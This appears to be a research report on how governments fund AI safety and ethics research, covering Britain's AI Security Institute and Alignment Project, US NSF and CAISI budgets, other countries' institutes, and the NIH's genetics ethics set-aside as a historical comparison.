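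The new scope was narrower than DSIT's 2023 plan, which had included work on bias. A researcher studying discrimination in hiring software could have made a reasonable case for AISI's support in 2023, but after the renaming would have had to look mainly to UKRI, which has not announced a reserved sum for responsible AI.

Some of the change was only in presentation. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start, and its early work on dangerous capabilities supports this. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a fund for areas critical to national security, but the fund covered protecting critical systems from failure as well as deliberate misuse. The systemic safety grants had also covered unexpected failures of AI systems, for example in finance.

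Research on loss of human control also continued after the renaming. Five months later, AISI launched the Alignment Project, which became its largest grant programme. The institute now describes even this work partly in terms of security. In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute asks applicants how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that "pose risks to our collective security", and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

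When the institute was renamed, it kept its staff and budget, but a minister changed what the money was for without a vote in Parliament. Ring-fencing the institute's budget would not have prevented that unless the ring-fence also fixed the institute's purpose.

### The Alignment Project

AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from British public bodies, foreign governments, companies and philanthropic donors. The project offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Canada's AI safety institute contributed up to $1 million for Canadian research, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to CIFAR (2025), the Canadian research organisation that handled Canada's share.

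The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its staff judged each one on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners had by then added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

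The planned schedule was fast for a public grant competition. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) scheduled one week for staff to sort the first applications and four weeks for shortlisted applicants to improve their proposals with help from a research sponsor. AISI aimed to tell these applicants the result in November but did not announce the awards until February 2026.

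The winners included two economists whom a safety fund might have missed, because specialist panels can easily undervalue work that crosses disciplines. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology study how rules and information affect behaviour. They and their colleagues are applying this research to AI systems, including to the question of what a system should remember and forget about its users.

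Another project shows how hard it can be to keep alignment funding out of capability research. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Their method should make training results more predictable, which could help developers steer models towards safer behaviour. But they will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, companies that train large models could use the finding whether or not they care about alignment.

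The project also had a potential conflict of interest. Yoshua Bengio sits on its advisory board, according to the UK government, and he founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. AISI says the reviewers and the moderation board made the final assessment, and there is no evidence that Bengio influenced it. He is also one of the best-known researchers in a small field, so a board without such ties would be hard to assemble. But AISI did not explain in its announcement how it had handled the connection.

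OpenAI's £5.6 million was about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million added after the launch. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company said its money would not affect which projects AISI chose and would only let the institute support more of the projects it had already vetted. Renaissance Philanthropy, a separate non-profit, administers the grant, so DSIT probably can't divert it to another programme. This may make OpenAI's money better protected than the department's own.

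The government and the AI Security Institute (AISI) said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer, but it did not. By mid-August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI said it still expected to run other grant programmes for academics.

The institute gave no reason, but it had probably run out of grant money. It reported awarding over £27 million in the first round, which was everything the partners had announced. A lack of applicants is a much less likely explanation, because the institute turned down 41 shortlisted proposals in that round. Funding them all would have cost about £18 million at the average grant size. Some were no doubt too weak to fund, but OpenAI's statement implies that at least some good ones could have been funded with more money.

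The Alignment Project funded research generously, but only for one round. The second round failed to open, and any researcher who had spent the spring preparing a proposal for it had no recourse. The 60 winners from the first round kept their grants, but some may need new funding as soon as those end.

### The October 2026 Budget

AISI's frozen allocation lasted less than a year of the four-year plan. On 24 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the institute, and he confirmed it in the Budget four days later. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money will pay for research, testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, had asked for more AISI funding before the Budget, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026), so the increase had some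 industry support.

HM Treasury did not say in its announcement how many years the £120 million would cover, so the annual increase could be modest or very large. In the same list, it specified that £23 million for another body, the AI Economics Institute, would cover three years. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) sets day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets up to 2029–30, so the £120 million may run to one of those dates. The table shows how the new money would change AISI's planned £60 million a year if AISI spends it evenly.

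| Years over which AISI spends the £120 million | Extra money a year | AISI's total budget a year |
|---|---|---|
| One | £120 million | £180 million |
| Two | £60 million | £120 million |
| Three | £40 million | £100 million |

Three years seems the most plausible of these, because the AI Security Institute had recruited only a little over 100 technical staff by August and would struggle to triple its work in a year. If all the money arrives by March 2030, it will raise the institute's four-year total from £240 million to £360 million.

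The Treasury also did not say how much of the £120 million is for research. The three purposes overlap. Developing a new method for detecting deception in a model is research, while running an established test on each new model is closer to inspection. AISI could spend most of the money on inspection without breaking the announcement's terms. That might be the best use of it, but university researchers would gain little. The announcement reserved no money for outside grants or for a second round of the Alignment Project.

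The Budget also provided £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats. This is mostly biology research, so little of the £100 million should count as AI safety research.

OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with resources worth up to £200 million, twice the government's contribution. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. None of this is cash, so the lab can't spend it on salaries or laboratory equipment.

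The stated value of the credits probably also exceeds what they cost the companies. A company that charges customers twice what it costs to run a model would spend £50 million to provide credits worth £100 million at the normal price. The credits could still be very useful to a lab that needs to run models on a large scale, and may save the government from buying the same computing.

Most of the rest of the package is for protection or economic growth. It includes £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in the country's computer systems and £60 million for a national cyber defence project. Another £40 million is for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). techUK put the whole package at more than £700 million, of which AISI's increase is about 17%.

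The AI Economics Institute is the clearest example of new research funding with a stated duration. Its £23 million will pay for three years of research on how AI affects jobs, productivity and living standards. Research on these social effects counts as ethics research under a broad definition, but it does not replace work on discrimination or privacy.

The Budget raises AISI's share of public AI research funding over the four years from 13% to 18%, if that funding is taken to consist only of UKRI's £1.6 billion AI strategy and AISI's budget. The true share is lower, because UKRI also funds AI research from its other budgets and AISI spends some of its money on work other than research. Even 18% is little more than half of the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues proposed for safety and ethics together.

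## How have the United States, the European Union and other governments funded it?

The United States protects little of its funding for AI safety research, and officials or Congress can change most of it from year to year. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major federal funder of university research, planned to spend $20 million on a competition for AI safety projects and has since closed it. The government's testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets about $10 million a year. The European Union funds research on trustworthy AI through much larger programmes but reserves no share of them for it. Canada, Singapore and Australia have each given a fixed sum to a national institute.

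### What Congress protects

The president's annual budget request does not bind Congress. For the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, the Trump administration requested a 57% cut to the NSF, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. It also requested a $325 million cut to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, MeriTalk reported. Congress rejected both cuts, and the president signed the resulting act on 23 January 2026.

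| Agency | 2025 budget | Requested for 2026 | Enacted for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $9.1 billion | About $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion |
| NIST | About $1.16 billion | About $0.83 billion | $1.85 billion |

The NSF figure for 2026 comes from ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*, and the NIST figure from *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress request more funding for the agency.

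NIST's total funding rose by about 60%, but funding for its own laboratories fell slightly. In a March 2026 budget presentation, NIST (2026) listed $843.9 million for its laboratory programmes, down from $857.2 million, and $405.3 million for outside projects that Congress had chosen. NIST planned to protect its work on emerging technology and cybersecurity and spread the reduction across its other work. AI research should therefore have avoided the largest cuts, but it did not share in the overall increase.

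Within NIST's budget, Congress set a minimum for AI research in general but only a maximum for CAISI. Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, quotes the instructions as "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to" $10 million of support through CAISI. NIST could follow both instructions by spending $53 million on measuring the accuracy of image-recognition software and $2 million on CAISI.

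NIST seems to have passed on the full amount. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received $10 million in 2026, as in each of the previous two years, so inflation has reduced what the money can buy.

The instructions also have less legal force than a statute. Congress put them in an explanatory statement, which accompanies the act and tells agencies how to divide their money. Instructions in the earlier House and Senate committee reports also apply unless the final agreement says otherwise, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). Agencies usually follow these instructions because the same committees will write their next budget, but courts generally do not enforce them unless the act makes them binding. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court let the Indian Health Service end a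 programme for disabled children because no statute required the spending, even though committees had discussed the programme in their reports.

Some parts of the 2026 legislation may be stronger. Gil Ruiz of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, told FedScoop that it included "meaningful guardrails" to help ensure agencies spend the money as intended.

The same contest began for 2027. The administration requested 9% less for the group of agencies that includes NIST and the NSF, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed $77.3 billion for the group. In November the Senate committee proposed $81.1 billion in its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.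 Neither proposal had become law by mid-November, when the government was running on a stopgap budget due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). A stopgap usually continues the previous year's funding and rarely pays for anything new, so a small institute that needs to grow can lose months even when both parties support it.

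### The National Science Foundation's safety competition

The clearest American ring-fence for AI safety research was a themed call called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $10 million in each of two years for research on making systems that learn from data safe with a high level of confidence. It expected to make about nine awards a year, of two sizes:

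| Type of project | Maximum grant | Maximum length | Awards a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | $800,000 | Three years | Up to five |
| Synergy | $1.5 million | Four years | Up to four |

If the NSF had made every award at its maximum size, it would have spent $10 million a year. It gave slightly more in the first round, as it announced in *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*. ExecutiveGov counted 11 projects, so the average grant was about $1 million.

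Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. A forum post, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, describes a year of negotiation before the launch and calls Open Philanthropy's support essential. If that is right, the grant helped to secure about $15 million of public money for a subject that the NSF might not have singled out otherwise. The NSF may still have taken that money from other computer science grants. To limit conflicts of interest, it barred staff of Open Philanthropy and its partner, Good Ventures, from taking part in any proposal.

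The NSF's rules addressed relabelling by excluding proposals that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better ordinary performance, such as higher accuracy on standard tasks. A team with a method for making a medical image classifier more accurate could not win a grant just by arguing that accurate classifiers harm fewer patients. Applicants also had to define in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would test it. For the larger grants, they had to run experiments on an actual system.

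The NSF's rules probably kept out some capability research, but they also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, which many people would count as safety research. A study of how to stop criminals from tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions might therefore have been ineligible. The call also concentrated on technical guarantees, so it offered little to researchers in law or social science.

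The last deadline was in January 2024, and the NSF has since archived the call. Grants could last up to four years, but the programme accepted no new applications after its second round. As with Britain's Alignment Project, the funder protected the grants it had awarded but did not commit to another round.

### Institutes, responsible technology and cancelled grants

The NSF also funds AI research institutes, which last longer than most of its grants and typically get about $20 million each over five years. Many study uses of AI in subjects such as farming, weather and education. In 2023, however, the NSF and NIST put $20 million into an institute for trustworthy AI in law and society, led by the University of Maryland. The award was as large as the whole safety competition, and it supports work on public participation and trust, which the competition mostly left out.

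In 2024 the NSF and five philanthropic partners opened a $16 million programme on the responsible design and use of technology. This was closer to ethics research, but it also covered technologies other than AI, so only part of the money could count as AI funding.

A signed grant does not guarantee funding in the United States, because federal rules allow agencies to include terms that let them end an award that no longer matches their priorities. In April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, and specifically named research on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. It cancelled more than a thousand within weeks, though courts later restored some. Researchers who study discrimination by AI systems were more exposed to this change than those who study mathematical guarantees of safety, even if their awards had the same formal protection.

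Congress's rejection of the 57% cut also did not guarantee that researchers would get the money on time. At a House hearing in July 2026, lawmakers asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and large gaps between planned and actual spending. He said he did not know the details (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The delayed grants equaled about 11% of the NSF's 2026 budget, although some may have come from earlier years.

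The White House's budget office had also proposed letting political appointees, rather than expert reviewers, choose which projects receive federal grants. Kratsios defended the change, arguing that too few grants go to groundbreaking ideas and that NSF awards would still depend on merit. Thousands of scientists objected. Under such a rule, money reserved for AI safety would still have to be spent on AI safety, but an appointee could fund work on foreign cyber-attacks over work on biased hiring software even if reviewers preferred the latter.

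### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI tests advanced AI models and develops standards for them. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It kept working on dangerous capabilities after the change, as did its British counterpart, which also dropped "safety" from its name.

The British AISI's planned budget of £60 million (about $80 million) a year is eight times CAISI's. The AI policy publication Transformer put the ratio at almost six to one in its July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and reported that AISI has more than three times as many staff. Transformer's ratio may be lower because CAISI can also draw on other NIST money.

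The government can restrict a research center without cutting its budget, as CAISI's recent history shows. According to Transformer, the White House removed the center's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started in April 2026. In May the Department of Commerce took details of the center's testing agreements with three companies off its website. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models. Testing and research continued, but outside researchers could no longer read the results, so the funding provided less of its intended public benefit.

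A bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a basis in law and $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

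| Annual funding for CAISI | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, 2025 and 2026 | $10 million | Provided |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Approved by the House science committee |
| Obernolte's estimate of need | About $100 million | Amendment withdrawn |

The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not by itself double its budget. Congress creates a programme and sets how much it may receive through authorisation, but provides the money through appropriation, which different committees handle. If Congress authorised $20 million for CAISI but appropriated $10 million, the center would have $10 million to spend. A statute could still help by specifying the center's tasks. If it required CAISI to publish its assessments, for example, officials could not lawfully tell it to stop.

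Kratsios agreed at the July hearing that CAISI would benefit from more resources. He said the government struggles to recruit people who can test advanced models because they can easily earn more at private companies. At a total cost of $400,000 a person, $10 million would pay for 25 specialists, with nothing left for computing.

### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended a safety research programme to make AI systems easier to interpret, control and defend against attack. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would lead it with CAISI and the NSF. The plan also recommended prioritising these subjects in the government's next research strategy. But it set no sum or deadline for the programme, so an agency could follow the recommendation with a project of $5 million or $500 million.

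Under the same plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. American policy in 2025 thus favored technical work on control over much of AI ethics. Researchers could cite the plan in support of work on how a model reaches a decision, but they had less reason to expect federal help for studying whether those decisions disadvantaged one racial group.

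The administration put far more money into using AI for science. At the hearing where he discussed CAISI's needs, Kratsios announced over $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy-led effort to speed up scientific research with AI. Agencies chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). If all the money went to those projects, they would receive an average of $18 million each, nearly twice CAISI's annual budget, but the real average is lower because some of the money is for datasets and research facilities.

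Much of this is not capability research in the usual sense. Using AI to design a better battery, for example, need not make AI systems more powerful. But the comparison shows that the government could find large sums for AI when it wanted to. Setting aside 1% would have provided $50 million for research on whether AI systems used in science are reliable and safe, two and a half times the planned budget of the NSF's safety competition.

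The $5 billion is probably not all additional money for science. Kovac reports that it comes from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, while overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. An agency with a shrinking budget can only reserve more for Genesis by cutting something else. That could include safety grants outside the mission, but nobody has yet published enough detail to show whether it does.

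Kratsios also released a report urging the government to move research money from universities towards individual scientists and systems suited to AI. That could help talented researchers without university posts, but it could also weaken the university departments that train new safety researchers.

### The European Union

The European Union funds AI research mainly through Horizon Europe, its research programme of about €95 billion for 2021–2027. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says it invests around €1 billion a year in AI through Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, a programme for putting digital technology into use. Some calls for proposals ask for trustworthy or human-centred AI. The Commission treats these qualities as part of good AI research, so spending on them is hard to isolate. A project to build a more reliable factory robot might count as AI development, safety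 research or both.

Neither programme reserves a share for AI safety or ethics, although the EU aims to devote at least 35% of Horizon Europe to climate objectives. The Commission could track AI safety spending in the same way. If 10% of the €1 billion went to safety and ethics, the field would have €100 million a year, more than AISI's planned budget before the October 2026 increase. However, officials could meet such a target without changing what researchers do, because they must decide how much of a project on, say, railway engineering counts towards climate objectives, and they can count generously.

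The European AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including ways to assess the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. Some of this work will produce new methods, but because the Commission is buying help with enforcement, contractors have less freedom than grant winners to pursue unexpected findings.

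### Canada, Australia and Asia

Canada's 2024 budget provided C$50 million over five years for a national AI safety institute, one of the clearest examples of a fixed sum with a stated term. This was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package, most of which was for computing power. The institute commissions part of its research through CIFAR, which also handled Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project.

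Singapore announced S$50 million in 2022 for a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The money came from the country's media and technology regulator and the National Research Foundation. The centre was to study several kinds of trust technology, including ways to analyse data without exposing it, so S$50 million is an upper limit on what the grant provided for AI safety. In 2024 the government also made the centre the country's AI safety institute.

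In late 2025 Australia committed A$29.9 million to a new AI Safety Institute. Kate Chaney has suggested A$100 million a year, more than three times that total.

South Korea's institute has a stronger legal basis because the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, allows the science ministry to run an AI safety research institute. The act does not fix an amount of funding, so it protects the institute's existence better than its budget. The institute is part of a large public electronics laboratory. Japan likewise placed its AI Safety Institute inside the existing Information-technology Promotion Agency. A host can provide staff and equipment quickly, but outsiders may struggle to tell how much of the host's budget goes to safety.

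China funds this research largely through existing institutions, including universities and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. A national association represents several of them abroad. The total may be large, but because it is spread across so many institutions, it is difficult to compare with the single annual budget of an institute such as AISI.

### A comparison of 24 countries

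The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats dedicated public money as one sign that a country is prepared for the risks of advanced AI. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing institute, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the study. It uses public information available by 31 August 2026 and covers 24 countries, including the United States, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, India and Brazil.

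The researchers asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. They grouped the questions under 22 indicators and gave each country a tier on each one, from S (highest) to D (lowest). Two of the questions concern money. The first is whether the country has a public budget or funding programme dedicated to AI governance, which can include money for a safety institute, and the second is whether the government has dedicated funding for AI safety research.

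For safety research, a country reaches tier S only if it has all four of the following:

- a national research body or programme
- dedicated government funding
- an official method of assessing AI risks
- a national report on safety or risk published since 2024

A country can reach tier A without dedicated funding if it meets the other three criteria. Under the written rules, a country with only dedicated funding would be in tier D, but its fund would probably count as a research programme, which would move the country up to tier B.

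| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A | Is dedicated money required? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and risk assessment | 11 of 24 | Only for tier S |
| Government resources and capacity to govern AI | 7 of 24 | Only for tier S |
| Setting and updating standards | 16 of 24 | No |

Countries were more likely to have working arrangements for writing standards than for researching safety or providing resources for their own oversight. According to the World Internet Conference, progress in safety research and adversarial testing is uneven because both depend on specialist teams, established tools and sustained investment. High-income countries did better overall, though the study deliberately gives no country an overall score or rank.

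These results do not show how many governments have ring-fenced funding, because they combine it with other arrangements. Some of the 11 countries in the top two tiers for safety research may have no such funding, because tier A does not require it, and some of the other 13 may have a fund but lack a national report.

Even a direct count of the answers about funding would miss most of what matters to researchers. A government that offered $1 million for one year would get the same "yes" as one that offered $80 million a year for four years. CAISI's $10 million ceiling would also count the same as a sum guaranteed by statute. A "yes" on enforcement or exercises required evidence of action, but an announced programme is enough for a "yes" on funding. The answer therefore doesn't show that researchers received the money, or that the fund added research that would not have happened anyway.

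A "no" is also uncertain, because it means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. This favours countries that publish detailed budgets. Some of the project's leaders and contributors come from organisations with an interest in the results, including the Beijing institute and companies such as Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. The yes-or-no method limits how much their opinions could affect the tiers, because written rules set the combination of answers needed for each tier. The project would be more useful for comparing funding if it also recorded the amount and term of the funding and who could cancel it.

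The last table applies those questions to the main programmes outside Britain. Genesis is included for comparison and is not a safety programme.

| Mechanism | Sum | Duration | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF safety competition | $20 million planned | Two rounds, now closed; grants of up to four years | Agency decision; the NSF can cancel some grants |
| NSF and NIST trustworthy AI institute | $20 million | Five years | Grant agreement |
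| NIST's AI research | At least $55 million | 2026 | Minimum in an explanatory statement |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | 2026 | Maximum in an explanatory statement |
| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | No published end date | Agency commitments |
| European AI Office safety contracts | About €9 million | Length of each contract | Contract |
| Canada's AI safety institute | C$50 million | Five years | Government budget decision |
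| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | From 2022 | Grant from public agencies |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | From 2026 | Government budget decision |

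## What happened when genetics and AIDS research had protected budgets?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, has set aside money to study the social effects of genetics since 1990. From the early 1990s until 2015, it also reserved about a tenth of its budget for AIDS. The genetics money built a lasting academic field and contributed to several laws, but it gave researchers little influence over the science they studied. The AIDS money paid for trials that changed treatment around the world. After the NIH stopped reserving this money, AIDS research kept its funding but lost much of its share of the budget.

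### From a press conference to a law

In 1988, James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, became the first NIH director of the Human Genome Project, an effort to map and sequence human DNA. At a press conference that October, he announced that part of the budget would pay for research on the project's effects on society. Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij (2014), in *Adapt or perish?*, describe the announcement as sudden and unexpected.

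There were good reasons to study those effects. Governments had used earlier ideas about heredity to justify forced sterilisation in the United States and the Holocaust in Europe. Genetic tests would also raise practical questions, such as whether an insurer could turn away a healthy woman because a test showed a high risk of cancer.

The programme became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that it began with 3% of the budget of the NIH's genome centre and reached 5% in 1991. The NIH invited the first applications in March 1989, before the genome project formally started. By September 1991 the centre had funded 25 grants and ten national conferences.

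The project's other main American funder, the Department of Energy, had at first reserved nothing. Al Gore, then a senator, learned this at a hearing in 1989. He told an official that setting money aside would be "a signal of whether you are really taken seriously or not". The department later committed 3% of its genome budget.

Congress made the NIH's share a legal requirement in 1993. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* shows that Congress added the words "not less than 5 percent" on 10 June that year. Watson and the Department of Energy had therefore started the set-aside by choice, and the NIH had run its part for about three years before the law required it. Some later papers, including *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers* (Bell, Ancillotti and colleagues, 2016), wrongly say that Congress imposed the 5% minimum in 1990.

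Under the law, the director can spend less than 5% in a given year only by certifying to two committees of Congress that too few ethics proposals meet the legal requirements for review. This exception means the institute doesn't have to fund poor projects to reach the minimum.

The size of the minimum depends on which budget the 5% applies to. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), as the centre has been called since 1997, applies it to the money it gives outside researchers. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) reports a resulting set-aside of $23.5 million in 2023. The law refers more broadly to money for the institute's general purpose, which includes planning and training. Five per cent of the institute's whole 2023 budget, roughly $660 million, would have been about $33 million.

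By the end of the 1999 financial year, the NIH had spent more than $58 million on ELSI and the Department of Energy about $18.2 million. These totals come from *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000) by ERPEG, an evaluation group that the two agencies had set up. The NIH had supported more than 190 projects and the department more than 95.

The NIH's annual spending has since grown with the institute's budget. The table uses rounded figures from Dolan and colleagues and adds the minimum that the 5% rule implies.

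| Year | Grants to outside researchers | 5% minimum | ELSI budget | ELSI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $391 million | $19.6 million | $21 million | 5.4% |
| 2019 | $405 million | $20.3 million | $21 million | 5.2% |
| 2020 | $430 million | $21.5 million | $22 million | 5.1% |
| 2021 | $437 million | $21.9 million | $23 million | 5.3% |

The institute could have given ELSI much more than the minimum, but in each of these years it stayed within about $1.5 million of it, so the minimum has worked almost like a fixed share. The Department of Energy, which the 1993 requirement did not cover, eventually closed its ELSI grant programme. No law prevented the closure, but the department may have had other reasons for it.

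### The 1996 dispute over independence

The two agencies shared a group of advisers called the ELSI working group, which included lawyers, ethicists, doctors and geneticists. The group also set up task forces on privacy and insurance, and its insurance recommendations reached the White House team planning health care reform.

Early in 1996 Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed a plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the working group, resigned in February. She accused Collins's centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions, and said he had begun to "stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without the group's approval. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but he thought its autonomy needed some limits because it was not a free-standing commission.

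The sociologist Troy Duster chaired the group temporarily after Andrews left. He wanted the group to be independent of the genome centre. He also thought it absurd to spend 95% of the money on sequencing and 5% on the social consequences, and suggested an equal split.

In April 1996 Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy appointed a committee to review the programme. It reported in December that the working group's mandate was too broad for any single body. It recommended a narrower group to coordinate research grants, and a separate committee under the health secretary to advise on genetics policy. The remaining members of the working group resigned, and by 1997 the group no longer existed. ERPEG and later advisory groups mainly reviewed the grants and suggested priorities.

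Dolan and colleagues suggest that Collins may have used the review to remove a group whose agenda differed from the NIH's, or that the review may simply have moved policy work to bodies better placed to do it. Both could be true. The health secretary did get an advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998, and a successor with a broader remit lasted until 2011. But few of the bodies that took over the policy work were truly independent of the NIH.

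The dispute never threatened the 5% requirement. The requirement obliged the centre to spend the money on ELSI research, but it didn't give the working group the right to choose its own members or publications.

### What the set-aside achieved

The programme's clearest achievement was to create a field. Dolan and colleagues write that before it began, there was almost no literature to help people think about the social effects of a new technology, apart from narrow technology assessments and some sociology. ELSI scholars have since produced thousands of books, articles and other materials. In 2020 the programme spent about $4 million, or 18% of its budget, on training people. Bell and colleagues report that a growing number of researchers call themselves ELSI scholars rather than lawyers, philosophers or sociologists.

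The research also changed how scientists and doctors work. It improved consent forms for genetic studies and helped the NIH write rules for sharing genetic data without exposing patients' identities. ERPEG credited a group of NHGRI-funded cancer studies with guidance on caring for people who carry genes that raise their risk of cancer. It thought the guidance would almost certainly not have existed, or would have been less careful, without them.

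The effect on national law is harder to measure. In 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which restricts how employers and health insurers can use genetic information. NHGRI claims only that ELSI research on privacy and discrimination "contributed momentum" to the act. The research also informed a report by the health secretary's advisory committee, and that report became part of the evidence in a case against Myriad Genetics. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled in that case that nobody can patent naturally occurring genes.

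Much of this evidence comes from people connected to the programme. NHGRI runs it, the agencies that ERPEG was evaluating appointed its members, and Dolan worked at a centre that the programme funded. Many patients, doctors and politicians had also campaigned for the 2008 act, which came 18 years after the programme began. ELSI research probably helped, but nobody can show that Congress would have failed to act without it.

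ERPEG found that most projects used surveys and clinical methods, and that too few examined the same issues through law, history or philosophy. Economists and anthropologists were scarce. ERPEG partly blamed the NIH's standard large-grant application form, which was long and suited laboratory science better than philosophical argument. The agencies also had no effective system for tracking what researchers published after a grant ended, so they could not tell how much some projects had produced.

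### Studying a science that pays the bills

The set-aside had critics from the start. Some genome scientists thought it was a waste of project money and feared it would suggest their work needed public scrutiny. Others saw it as a political concession that Watson was willing to make to get the genome sequenced. Andrews reported that Watson had told a meeting he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". She was an opponent, and Watson may have been joking.

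A more serious criticism is that the researchers depended on the institution they were studying. The NIH wanted genetics to succeed, so an ethicist who hoped for another grant might avoid questions that could embarrass the agency. *We have never been ELSI researchers* (Myskja, Nydal and Myhr, 2014) quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who told Congress that people who study the ethics of new technology tend towards comfortable and even trivial questions. It also mentions the bioethicist Art Caplan's joke that the programme was a full employment act for his profession.

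Critics also say that ELSI researchers studied the consequences of genetics but could not steer the science. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* (Dreiman and Green, 2025) attributes this argument to the philosopher Philip Kitcher. For example, an ELSI researcher could easily have got funding to study how doctors should tell patients about a dangerous gene. It would have been much harder to use the programme to ask whether the government should spend less on sequencing and more on clinics, and no one at the NIH would have had to act on the answer.

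Myskja and colleagues reply that there is little evidence for the charge of timidity. Some ELSI researchers surely chose easy questions, but that would be true of any large programme. To show that ELSI research was timid in general, critics would need to examine a large sample of it, which Winner and others had not done. Zwart and colleagues add that the programme produced some very critical work, including Lily Kay's history of the links between molecular genetics and the American military. A few critical books do not prove that the research was bold in general, but they do show that the programme allowed dissent.

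The spending figures partly support the defenders. In 2023, 71% of the set-aside went to research and training that investigators had proposed themselves, and only 3% to ELSI work embedded in larger genetics projects. But researchers still had to choose subjects within the institute's priorities. ERPEG's finding that few studies looked at the broader effects of genetics also fits the critics' account, although ERPEG partly blamed the application process.

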